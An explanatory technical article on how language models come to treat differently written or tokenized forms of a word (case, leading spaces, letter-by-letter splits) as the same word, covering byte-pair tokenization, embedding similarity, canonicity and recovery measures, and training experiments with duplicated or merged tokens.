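# How language models learn to treat different written forms of a word as the same word

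## Words, tokens and the layers of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The pieces, called tokens, can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Each token has its own number in a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into token numbers for the network and turns the network's output numbers back into text.

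This conversion preserves details that most readers ignore. The strings "now", "Now" and " now" (with a space in front) typically have three different numbers, and "n o w" becomes three tokens. These are surface variants, different ways of writing or tokenizing the same word, and a model usually responds to them in much the same way. Canonicalization is how a model gives such variants a shared internal representation. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but unusual capitalization, spacing or encoding can weaken those refusals. One possible reason is that canonicalization fails.

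### How a tokenizer cuts text

Most current models use some version of byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by merging symbols that often stand next to each other. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) works through the toy string aaabdaaabac. The most frequent pair is "aa", so the algorithm creates a new symbol Z for it, and the string becomes ZabdZabac. Next it replaces "ab" with Y, giving ZYdZYac, and then "ZY" with X, giving XdXac. The string has shrunk from eleven symbols to five, while the vocabulary has grown from four entries to seven. A real tokenizer starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeats the procedure over a large body of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, that size was 50,257. To tokenize new text, the program applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

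This procedure has no special rule for capital letters. A computer stores "N" and "n" as different bytes, so the merges that produce "now" do not produce "Now", which gets its own entry only if its byte sequence is common enough.

Spaces matter because a fixed rule cuts the text into chunks called pretokens before any merging, and in the GPT family a single space normally joins the word after it. Merges cannot cross the boundary between two pretokens, as *TokEval* (2026) explains, so a token can never be longer than one pretoken. The cutting rules differ between models. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4o's rule as "CamelCase-aware", meaning that it starts a new pretoken where a capital follows a lower-case letter, as in "PlayStation". Under that rule, a stray capital in the middle of a word can split the word into pretokens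 that cannot be merged.

A text's canonical tokenization is the sequence of tokens that a tokenizer normally produces for it. Other sequences often spell the same text. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, give the example of "schematics" in the tokenizer of GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Its canonical tokenization is sche + mat + ics, but the vocabulary also contains "schematic" and "s", and a researcher can feed those two tokens to the model directly. The network then receives different numbers for the same text.

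Token numbers carry no information about spelling. In the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), " world" is 1917 and "World" is 10343. The network uses each number only to select a row in the embedding table, a large grid of adjustable parameters, and then works with the contents of that row. If someone renumbered the whole vocabulary at random and shuffled the rows to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So the model has to learn during training, from the texts in which "now" and "Now" occur, that the two tokens are related. The numbers can also differ between models. OpenAI's developer help page *Understanding and counting tokens* notes that they depend on the encoding, and gives "red", "Red" and " red" as strings that an encoding can represent differently.

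### One word in nine forms

Written forms of the same word can have very different tokens, as the table shows for "signature" under GPT-J's tokenizer. In the table, ␣ marks a space and a dot separates tokens. The first eight rows come from Kaushal and Mahowald. The last follows from the cutting rule, which makes each spaced letter a separate pretoken.

| Written form | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
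| signature | sign · ature | 2 |
| Signature | Sign · ature | 2 |
| SIGNATURE | SIGN · ATURE | 2 |
| ␣signature | ␣signature | 1 |
| ␣Signature | ␣Signature | 1 |
| ␣SIGNATURE | ␣SIGN · ATURE | 2 |
| SigNature | S · ig · Nature | 3 |
| ␣SiGNATURE | ␣Si · GN · ATURE | 3 |
| s i g n a t u r e | s · ␣i · ␣g · ␣n · ␣a · ␣t · ␣u · ␣r · ␣e | 9 |

In the middle of a sentence, the lower-case word "signature" is a single token. At the start of a text, it has no space before it and splits into "sign" and "ature", neither of which is the mid-sentence token. The all-capitals version shares no token with any lower-case version. One of the three tokens in "SigNature" is "Nature", which elsewhere stands for a different word.

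Newer tokenizers behave similarly. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compares how the tokenizers of the Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models and of OpenAI's gpt-oss split "running" under different capitalizations. "running" and "Running" are single tokens in all of them. "RUNNING" is usually split into RUN · NING, though Mistral's tokenizer splits it into three tokens and Gemma 2's keeps it whole. All of them split the alternating form "RuNnInG" into Ru · N · n · In · G.

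The effect is milder over a whole prompt than these examples suggest. Dillitzer and colleagues used the Qwen2.5 tokenizer on prompts that averaged 202 tokens, and found that putting everything in capitals added 7.7% to the token count, while lower case changed it by less than 0.1%. Alternating case throughout the context, with the answer in capitals, added 22.7%.

Ordinary training text contains much of this variety, although some forms of a common word appear very rarely. Kaushal and Mahowald searched one sixth of the Pile, the public corpus used to train GPT-J, for 466 common long words. Capitalization alone produced about six tokenizations per word. With spaces and one-letter misspellings included, the average was 213.

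### How much of a vocabulary is duplication

Near duplicates are separate vocabulary entries that differ only in case, a leading space or a similar small mark. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, counted them by mapping every entry to a plain form and measuring how much the vocabulary shrank:

near-duplicate rate = 1 − (entries after merging ÷ entries before merging)

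A rate of 43% means merging would remove 43 of every 100 entries. The three right-hand columns below overlap, so they do not add up to the total.

| Vocabulary | Size | All merged | Case only | Space only | Plural "s" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 65k | 46% | 23% | 25% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100k | 43% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma 7B | 256k | 39% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral | 32k | 37% | 32% | 15% | 23% |
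| Llama 1 and 2 | 32k | 35% | 31% | 17% | 22% |

The totals of 35% to 46% are somewhat too high here because they merge "individual" with "individuals", which differ in more than writing. They also merge some entries that only look alike. For example, " he" with a leading space is a pronoun, while "he" without the space can be a fragment of "breathe". Schäfer and colleagues inspected 100 random pairs that differed only by a space and judged that 53 had closely similar meanings. About half of the other 47 clearly differed in use, and the rest were fragments too short to judge.

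These vocabularies date from 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-4o's newer vocabulary of 200,000 tokens still has this duplication. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) stripped those tokens down to alphabetic characters, which left 91,206 distinct strings. Ignoring case left 72,151, about a fifth fewer.

Land and Meister (2026) count how many forms of each word have their own entry in cl100k, the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A word can have up to six entries: lower case, title case and capitals, each with and without a leading space. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 as single tokens, in an average of 4.2 forms each. It has all six forms for 771 of them.

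Another of their counts probably matters more for canonicalization. For 5,178 words, cl100k has a single token for one form and splits the other, into two pieces in 89% of cases and into more in the rest. For instance, " together" is one token, while "together" without the space is to · gether. When both forms are single tokens, a model can in principle treat them as the same word by giving their rows in the embedding table similar contents. When one form is split, the model first has to combine its pieces.

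The amount of duplication also depends on the language. Land and Meister trained tokenizers of about 35,000 entries with the usual space convention. With byte-pair encoding, 37% of the English entries had a partner that differed only in case. For Arabic, whose script has no capitals, the figure was 2%. Korean had the most space duplicates, at 39%, against 25% for English. (They count both members of a pair, so their percentages run higher than Schäfer and colleagues' would for the same vocabulary.)

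### What happens inside the network

The row that a token number selects is the token's embedding, a vector, or long list of numbers. Vectors of 4,096 numbers are common in models with public weights, according to teaching material from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Training adjusts the numbers, and tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar vectors.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process these vectors in a stack of layers. The small GPT-style model in Schäfer and colleagues' experiments has 12 layers and vectors of length 768, and large models have several dozen layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a typical layer does this to the vector x at one position:

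x′ = x + output of the attention heads
x″ = x′ + output of the MLP block

Each step adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so information from the original token can still be present at the last layer, along with what the layers in between have added.

An attention head moves information between positions. For the current position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It uses these weights to average vectors derived from those positions, then adds a transformed version of the result to the current position's residual stream. A layer contains many heads with different learned parameters. On the tokens sign · ature, for example, a head at "ature" might give most of its weight to "sign" and copy information about it.

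A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If the vector contains a particular combination of features, such as "this position holds *ature*" and "the previous token was *sign*", the block can add new features to it.

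After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against an output vector for every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The differences between forms matter again at this step, because a model that had discarded the distinction between "now" and "Now" could not assign a higher probability to "Now" after a full stop.

In these models, a position can't attend to later positions. If "signature" is split into "sign" and "ature", the vector at "sign" therefore can't contain information from the "ature" that follows. The model can first represent a whole split word at the position of its last piece. It combines the pieces largely in its early layers, a process known as detokenization.

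### Comparing and altering the vectors

Researchers compare two vectors most often by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (1, 2) and (2, 1) it is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Length does not affect the result, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1. In many models even the vectors of unrelated words point in partly the same direction, so a score means little until it is compared with the scores of unrelated words. Later layers may also treat two vectors with a high score differently, because they may respond to the small difference that remains.

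Probing is a way to find out what information a vector contains. A researcher freezes the model, collects its vectors, and trains a small classifier to predict some property from them. Kaushal and Mahowald used probing to study spelling. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a classifier to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contained that letter. Half of the examples did, and forms of the same word never appeared in both the training and the test data. On GPT-J's embeddings, the classifiers reached an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms, of 93.7 out of 100. On random vectors they scored 48.4, about chance. So GPT-J's embeddings contain a good deal of information about spelling, even though its token numbers contain none. The weakness of probing is that a classifier can find information the model never uses.

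Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its internal state, by changing that state. For example, a researcher might run the prompt "The opposite of HOT is" and save the residual stream at "HOT" in some layer, then run "The opposite of tall is" and overwrite the vector at "tall" in the same layer with the saved one. If the model now predicts "cold" where it would have predicted "short", the saved vector carried the meaning of "hot" despite the capitals, and the later layers used it. If the prediction doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the vector may have lacked the information or the model may have already copied what it needed about "tall" to another position.

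## What counts as treating two forms as the same word

Search engines use rules to treat different forms of a word as the same. *Normalization (equivalence classing of terms)*, a section of a 2008 textbook, describes the usual method, which it calls "canonicalizing tokens". A program maps both "anti-discriminatory" and "antidiscriminatory" to a single term, so that a search for either finds both. Such a rule treats two forms as either the same or different, regardless of the text they appear in.

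A language model has no such step. "Now" and "now" enter it as different vectors, which may be more similar in some layers than in others, and similar enough for one purpose but not another. Saying that a model treats them as the same word can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one doesn't settle whether the others are true.

Canonicalization concerns differences in writing, not in grammar. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how models represent words, counts "Walk" at the start of a sentence as "walk" but counts "walking" separately. Some older language software goes further and maps "am", "are" and "is" to "be", which the textbook chapter *Regular Expressions, Tokenization, Edit Distance* calls lemmatization.

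### Four separate claims

For "now" and "n o w", the possible meanings are these:

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Similarity | In some layer, the vectors for the two forms point in more nearly the same direction than the vectors of unrelated words do. |
| Decodability | A researcher can work out from the vector for "n o w" that the word is "now". |
| Replaceability | A researcher can overwrite the vector for "now" with the one for "n o w", and the output stays the same. |
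| Same behavior | The model makes the same predictions, or gives the same answers, for both forms. |

Replaceability comes closest to what canonicalization means. Two forms share a representation, at a given layer and in a given context, if replacing one form's vector with the other's doesn't change the outputs that depend only on which word it is. The vectors can still carry the difference in capitals or spacing. For example, replacing the vector for "HOT" with the one for "hot" shouldn't stop the model from giving "cold" as the opposite, but it may change whether the model writes the answer in capitals.

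Complete sameness would be a much stricter condition. Schäfer and colleagues call tokens perfectly interchangeable if the earlier text doesn't affect which one appears and the choice doesn't affect what follows. "Now" and "now" fail this test because a preceding full stop makes "Now" much more likely. In the small model that Schäfer and colleagues trained, the embeddings of natural near duplicates had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.4. Merging the duplicates made the model's predictions worse, so at least some of the difference between the forms is useful.

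The similarity between two forms' vectors doesn't determine whether a model treats the forms the same way. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a later layer that uses only the second number receives opposite values from them. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, but a layer that uses only the first number receives the same value from both.

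Something like the second case may be common in practice. Dillitzer and colleagues put the part of a prompt that contained the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case. Attention shifted toward the capitals in every non-reasoning model they tested, so the models processed the two forms differently, but the answer often stayed the same and there was no consistent effect on accuracy.

A model can also treat two forms as the same word in one kind of output but not in another. For example, it might correctly explain a request written in either form but refuse only one version. Researchers who report "same behavior" therefore have to specify which behavior they compared.

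### Canonicity

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measure similarity for words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole. They run a model once on the word as a single token and once on the same word split into pieces, and compare the results:

canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole)

Here h_split is the residual stream at the last piece of the split word, and h_whole is the residual stream at the single token. Busigin and Pinter take both after the second-to-last layer because the last layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token. Most of their experiments use Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers.

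A high cosine matters only if the model also behaves alike on both inputs. To check this, they compared the model's next-token predictions after the split word and after the whole one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) ÷ q(t))

The sum is over all tokens t in the vocabulary, where p(t) is the probability of t after the whole word and q(t) is its probability after the split word. The result is 0 if the predictions are identical. If two continuations had probabilities of 50% each after the whole word, but 65% and 35% after the split word, the result would be about 0.05.

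Busigin and Pinter report that value for "advanced" split as ad · vanced. The likely continuations include "technology" and "manufact", as they do for the whole word. After advance · d, the model instead predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet". A person would probably find the second split more natural because it keeps "advance" intact, so how sensible a split looks is a poor guide to how well a model handles it.

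The table gives more examples. Busigin and Pinter chose them from the words with the largest gap between their best and worst splits, so they are extreme cases.

| Input | Canonicity | KL | Likeliest next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | | | in (21.1%) |
| sh · own | 0.96 | 0.06 | in (19.6%) |
| show · n | 0.29 | 4.51 | ights (4.1%) |
| median | | | household (10.6%) |
| med · ian | 0.92 | 0.31 | et (8.5%) |
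| media · n | 0.26 | 5.85 | ation (15.9%) |
| cried | | | out (13.4%) |
| c · ried | 0.92 | 0.27 | out (14.8%) |
| cr · ied | 0.29 | 4.26 | ie (41.8%) |

After show · n and media · n, the model again seems to read the final n as the start of a new word, here "nights" and "nation". High similarity doesn't guarantee the same behavior. The split med · ian has a canonicity of 0.92, yet the probability of "household", the most likely continuation of the whole word "median", drops from 10.6% to below 4%.

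Across all two-piece splits, canonicity predicts behavior well. In the top fifth by canonicity (average 0.97), the most likely next token is the same as for the whole word 78% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.09. In the bottom fifth, the tokens match 24% of the time and the divergence is 1.86. Average canonicity there is still 0.65, which would look like high similarity to anyone who didn't know the range.

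Busigin and Pinter use the second-to-last layer, where the rank correlation between canonicity and KL divergence on Llama 2 7B is −0.86, the strongest of all 32 layers. They argue that using a neighboring layer instead of the strongest one would have given much the same result, because the correlation levels off across the late layers in each of the twelve models they tested.

Busigin and Pinter also checked the measure by activation patching. The split err · or has low canonicity (0.48) and po · or has high canonicity (0.91), though both end in the same piece. They copied one early activation at "or" from the run on po · or into the run on err · or, and repeated this for thousands of similar pairs. The late-layer vector and the predictions both moved toward those of the donor word, in this case "poor". The most likely next token matched the donor word's in 27.6% of pairs, compared with 3.5%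 without patching and 3.9% when the activation came from an unrelated word.

A more basic objection is that canonicity treats the model's own vector for the single token as the right answer. A split word could lead to a different vector that works equally well in the later layers, and canonicity would count it as a partial failure. Busigin and Pinter accept this, noting that the agreement with behavior is strong but not absolute. They limit their conclusions to how models produce vectors that resemble the single-token one.

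The measure also needs a single token to compare with, which rules out most rare words, technical terms and names. It doesn't apply directly to capitals either, because "Now" and "now" are different strings and there is good reason for their vectors to differ somewhat. The pieces ad · vanced and the token "advanced" spell the same string, so any difference between their vectors is a by-product of the splitting.

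A replacement test can cover words that have no single token. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 7B to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word with a single vector. They took this vector from the last piece of a multi-token word in an earlier run. With vectors from the best layers, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Success is good evidence that the vector identifies the word, but failure may only mean that a vector from the middle of the network is unsuitable as input. The test also doesn't show whether the model can use the word's meaning, only whether it can reproduce the word.

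### Decoding and the recovery score

In decoding, researchers start from the unusual form and look for the normal token. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words at random, for example "cats" into ca · ts, and searched the embedding table for the entry closest to the vector at the last piece at each layer. For 93.2% of the split words, that entry was the original word in at least one layer. Counting a match at any layer is generous, but more than 80% of the words still matched at the best single layer.

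Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, extend the idea to whole questions that a model receives letter by letter. At each letter's position they score the hidden state against every row of the embedding table and keep the five best tokens. The recovery score for a layer is then

R = |T ∩ P| ÷ |T|

where T is the set of tokens in the question's canonical tokenization, without repeats, and P is the set of all tokens decoded at any position in that layer. Suppose that "What is natural gas?" normally has five tokens, counting the question mark, and that P contains all of them except "natural". Then R is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8.

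This formula ignores position. The example has 20 characters, so P can hold up to 100 tokens, and "gas" counts as recovered even if it appears only among the letters of "natural", perhaps because the model is predicting it as the next word. To address this, Yang and colleagues use a stricter version that counts a token only if they can decode it at one of its own letters. The scores fall slightly, but the ranking of the models and the pattern across layers stay the same. They also varied the number of tokens kept per position from 1 to 20. Keeping more raises the score without changing the pattern, so comparisons between layers are more reliable than any single percentage.

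High recovery is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. The table shows each model's results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, alongside its best recovery score in any layer.

| Model | Recovery score | Accuracy lost with letter-by-letter input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 2.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | 35.8 points |

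Llama recovers more tokens than Qwen but loses far more accuracy. This may be partly because Llama recovers most of its tokens only in later layers. Qwen's result is more puzzling because it recovers 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters, which presumably include most of the words that matter for a science question. Either Qwen can answer without recovering many of those words, or it represents them in a way that this decoding method misses.

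Decodability has the same weakness as probing, because the model may never use what a researcher can read out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and test whether the model uses the recovered word by removing it. They subtract the part of the residual stream at the word's letters that points along the word's output vector. Accuracy drops substantially when the subtraction starts in early layers, which is better evidence that the model uses the recovered words than any recovery score.

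### Forms that should stay apart

All of these measures treat more merging as better, but some pairs should stay separate. Case folding, which makes every letter lower case, would turn "US" the country into "us" the pronoun. *Regular Expressions, Tokenization, Edit Distance* notes that case folding helps in search and speech recognition, but that in translation and similar tasks the harm from losing such distinctions can outweigh the benefit. *Capitalization/case-folding* (2008) gives other examples, including the Fed (the US central bank), which becomes "fed", and surnames such as Bush and Black, which become ordinary words.

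"Polish" and "polish" are harder, because both take a capital at the start of a sentence, where only context shows which word is meant. Truecasing software uses context to decide which capitals to keep. A language model can use context too, but at each position it can use only the text up to that point. In "Polish the table", nothing before the first word shows that it is a verb, so it isn't a failure if the model's vector at that position differs from the one for "polish" in mid-sentence.

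Two forms can also count as the same word in only one direction. In an example from *Normalization (equivalence classing of terms)*, someone who searches for "windows" may want the Windows operating system, but someone who searches for "window" almost certainly doesn't. Putting "window", "windows" and "Windows" in one class would lose this distinction. Similarly, replacing one form's vector with another's in a model may work while the reverse fails, so researchers need to try both.

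When "breathe" is split so that its last token is "he", the vector at that position should come to resemble the one for "breathe". A close match with the pronoun " he" would be an error, because it would merge the token rather than the whole word. The model makes a similar error with advance · d, where it treats the final piece as if it belonged to a different word.

Variable names and passwords require a model to keep the exact form even when it has recognized the word. In Python, "total" and "Total" are separate variables, although both names suggest a sum. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a model needs different tokens to distinguish the variants, but then has to learn the word's spelling many times over. "Maple7" and "maple7" are different passwords, and a model should say so even if it has canonicalized "Maple" and "maple". To test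 whether it has, a researcher would have to ask something that doesn't depend on the capital, such as what kind of plant each password names.

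## How training brings the forms of a word together

Before training, the rows for "now" and "Now" in the embedding table contain unrelated random numbers, so any similarity between them after training comes from the text in which the two tokens occur.

### Similar contexts lead to similar updates

Training repeats one small step many times. The model predicts the next token at each position in a batch of text, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. In its simplest form, the adjustment to a token's output vector is

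change in w(v) = η × (y(v) − p(v)) × h

Here w(v) is the output vector of token v, h is the final vector at the current position, and p(v) is the probability the model gave v. y(v) is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token, and η is a small constant. Suppose "now" comes next, and the model gave it 30% and "Now" 5%. The output vector of "now" moves toward h by 0.7ηh, and that of "Now" moves away by 0.05ηh. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pull on the correct token and push on all the others. A single example therefore separates the two forms slightly. Over many examples, they come together only if similar vectors h precede both.

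A token's input row, by contrast, changes only in training steps whose text contains that token, and the change depends on what follows the token. If "now" and "Now" are both often followed by "that", "the" or a comma, adjustments that improve the predictions after one will tend to suit the other. *Context Staircase* (2026) tracked this in language-model training and found that the similarities among embeddings first reflect which tokens have similar successors, and later reflect the wider context as well.

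Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive what a simplified transformer, with attention but no MLP blocks, learns in its first steps. One quantity in their formulas measures how interchangeable two tokens i and j are. Leaving out a small correction, it is

P(i) × P(j) × Σ P(k before i) × P(k before j)

where P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two tokens, and the sum runs over every token k that can come directly before them. Suppose that "now" follows "right" half the time and "is" the other half. For a form with the same predecessors, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. For a capitalized form that follows a full stop 80% of the time and "right" 20% of the time, it is only 0.1. The derivation strictly covers only early training, though Im and colleagues found that the weights of their trained model still matched it later on.

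This suggests that "now" and "Now" should end up only partly similar, since mostly the same words follow them but different tokens precede them.

The formula also includes frequencies, so if one form is a hundredth as common as another, its term shrinks a hundredfold. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, observed the effect of frequency in two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, whose developers published hundreds of checkpoints (saved stages of training). They sorted the 1,000 most common words into ten bands by frequency. The embeddings lost all trace of their random starting values only in the top band, the 100 most common words. In the other bands, the distances between words at the end of training still correlated with the distances at the start. Land and Meister point out that a rare form of a common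 word has the same problem as a rare word, because its row changes only when that form occurs.

### Giving every token a twin

Schäfer and colleagues tested how far this process goes when the contexts are identical by design. They took a vocabulary of 16,000 entries, added a second copy of each, and trained a small GPT-style model on 1.2 billion tokens of text from books. They chose which copy appeared at each position by coin flip. The copies had separate random starting vectors, so the model could learn the 16,000 pairings only from the text.

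Comparing this model with a normal one takes some care, because the duplicated model also has to guess the coin flips. The standard score is perplexity, where lower is better:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p(correct token))

Suppose both models give "mat" a 40% chance of being the next word, and "mat" is correct. The normal model's perplexity on that token is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. The duplicated model has to split its 40% between two copies of "mat", so the correct copy gets 20% and the perplexity is 5, although the model predicts words just as well. Over a whole text, the random choice between copies would by itself double the perplexity.

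Schäfer and colleagues therefore use projected perplexity, which adds up the probabilities of all the forms of a word before scoring:

p(word | earlier tokens) = Σ p(form | earlier tokens)

In the example, this restores the 40% and the score of 2.5. When the copies are perfectly interchangeable, an ideal model would reach the same projected perplexity with either vocabulary. Any remaining difference therefore shows how imperfectly a real model generalizes from one copy to the other.

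| Training | Small model (111M parameters) | Medium model (370M parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal vocabulary | 21.9 | 16.3 |
| Normal vocabulary, 85% of the data | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Normal vocabulary, 50% of the data | 25.3 | |
| Every token duplicated | 22.7 | 16.7 |

The models with duplicated tokens did about as well as normal models trained on 85% of the data, so they needed roughly 17% more data for the same result. Each copy appeared only half as often as the original token, so if a small model had learned every copy in isolation, it should have scored 25.3 or worse (lower is better). It scored 22.7, which means most of what it learned about one copy also helped with the other. The loss in data efficiency stayed about the same with up to three times as much training data.

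The embeddings of the two copies reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the similarity was higher for frequent tokens. To test whether this happens only in transformers, Schäfer and colleagues trained word2vec on the same data. Word2vec is a much simpler method from 2013 that learns word vectors from neighboring words. Its vectors for the two copies were even more similar, which is good evidence that the shared contexts cause the alignment.

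When Schäfer and colleagues duplicated only half of the vocabulary, prediction quality fell about 50% more for duplicated tokens than for the rest, and it fell most for infrequent ones. In a neural network, each copy has its own output vector, which moves toward the right contexts half as often as a single shared vector would. A program that predicts words from simple counts wouldn't have this problem, because the counts for the two copies add up to the original count.

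The model could also transfer later training from one copy to the other. Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, using only the first copy of each token and keeping the embeddings fixed. Accuracy was 71% with the first copies and 71% with the second, which had never appeared in the fine-tuning data, compared with 72% for the normal model. The copies therefore behaved equivalently on these tasks even though their vectors were not identical. This is encouraging for later training that uses only ordinary forms, including training to refuse, but real forms of a word are less alike than these copies.

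### Merging real near duplicates

In a normal vocabulary, near duplicates such as "now" and "Now" reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. This may be because the rarer form received too few updates, or because the forms differ in use, in which case a good model should keep them somewhat apart.

To separate these, Schäfer and colleagues merged the near duplicates into single entries and trained new models. If the forms were equivalent, merging should help slightly, because every occurrence would then update the same embedding row. The table gives projected perplexity, which is comparable only within a column. The model in the last row also received a learned vector marking each token that was not originally in the plain form.

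| Vocabulary | Space merged | Case merged | Plural "s" merged | All merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | 21.80 | 21.50 | 21.56 | 20.99 |
| Merged entries | 22.14 | 21.87 | 21.82 | 22.08 |
| Merged entries with marker vector | 21.92 | 21.45 | 21.59 | 21.15 |

Merging made every model worse. Each single merge hurt performance about as much as removing 5% to 10% of the training data. Merging everything removed 29% of the vocabulary. If the forms had been equivalent, this would have lowered perplexity by roughly 0.2, but perplexity rose by 1.1.

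The projected score doesn't ask a model to predict capitals or spaces, so the damage must come from elsewhere. Schäfer and colleagues derive the following relation for ideal models, with uncertainty measured as entropy:

uncertainty with separate forms = uncertainty with merged forms − information that earlier forms give about the next word

For example, "announced" is a likely continuation of "Apple" and "pie" of "apple". If both forms share a token, even a perfect model has to divide its probability between the two continuations. The last term is therefore positive for real near duplicates, though it was zero for the artificial copies because a coin flip carries no information about the next word. Merging the forms in the output also hurt slightly, presumably because one output vector had to suit the contexts of both.

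Adding the marker vector recovered most of the loss. The vector is the same for every word, so under the case merge "Now" enters the model as the vector for "now" plus the vector for "not plain lower case". When everything was merged, the model had three such vectors, one for each kind of difference. For the single merges, results with the marker were statistically indistinguishable from those with separate entries. So most of what a model of this size gains from separate entries for "now" and "Now" comes from a difference that works the same way for every word.

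Some of the difference is specific to each word, though. With everything merged, the model remained significantly worse even with the marker vectors, and sharing a row never brought the gain that the artificial duplicates had led Schäfer and colleagues to expect. Adding the marker to "apple" gives later layers enough information to recognize the company, but they still have to learn that capitalizing this particular word changes its meaning.

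These models had around 100 million parameters. For much larger models, *Lost in Space* (2025) reports an average cosine similarity between tokens that differ only in a leading space of 0.369 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.386 in Llama 3.1 70B. If insufficient training were the main reason for the 0.4 in the small model, these figures should be much higher. They are more consistent with a lasting difference in how the two forms are used. Frequency may still contribute, since the tokenizers of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models produce tokens with a leading space about 2.5 times as often as tokens without one. Cosine similarities alone can't settle the question, and there is no comparable merging experiment at this scale.

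### Marking capitals and word boundaries separately

A tokenizer can also let the forms of a word share a vocabulary entry while preserving the difference between them. Land and Meister do this by placing an extra token, a boundary marker written here as |, on both sides of every word. They then remove a single space between two markers, so "the cat" becomes |the||cat|. To decode the text, a program replaces each pair of adjacent markers with a space and deletes the remaining markers. A "the" directly after a quotation mark also becomes |the|, so the word has the same form whether or not a space precedes it.

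Two more codes represent capitals. "Ash" becomes a title-case code followed by |ash|, and "ASH" becomes an upper-case code followed by |ash|. Words with mixed capitalization stay unchanged because one code could not restore them. The program also leaves a word unchanged if lower-casing it would lose information, as happens with the Turkish letter İ. The original text is therefore always recoverable.

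Land and Meister trained models of 298 million parameters with these tokenizers and measured bits per byte, the average amount of information still needed, given a model's predictions, to reproduce each byte of a text. A lower score is better. Unlike projected perplexity, this score includes capitals and spaces, so a model can't improve its score by ignoring them. The table shows the results for byte-pair encoding, averaged over three training runs, and their differences from the result for the usual leading-space convention.

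| Tokenizer | English | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual convention | 0.8853 | 0.5503 | 0.8543 |
| Markers on words | −0.0085 | −0.0071 | +0.0003 |
| Markers on words, punctuation and digits | −0.0053 | −0.0068 | +0.0003 |
| The same markers plus case codes | −0.0060 | −0.0081 | +0.0003 |

All the English and Russian improvements are statistically significant but small, at about 1% or less in English and up to 1.5% in Russian. The Korean differences are not significant. A second vocabulary-building method gave the same pattern.

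The Korean result makes the explanation less certain. Korean had the largest share of space duplicates, and the markers removed all of them. If that duplication had been the main problem, Korean should have gained the most. Land and Meister leave this open, noting that the markers both let more occurrences of a word update the same row and indicate where words begin and end. Either effect could explain the English and Russian gains.

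The case codes removed little duplication. The vocabulary-building algorithm can merge a code with the word after it, which recreates a separate entry for "The". In English, the share of entries that differ from another entry only in case fell from 37.4% to 33.6%. Adding the codes to the boundary markers improved the English score by a further 0.0007 with byte-pair encoding and 0.0045 with the other method.

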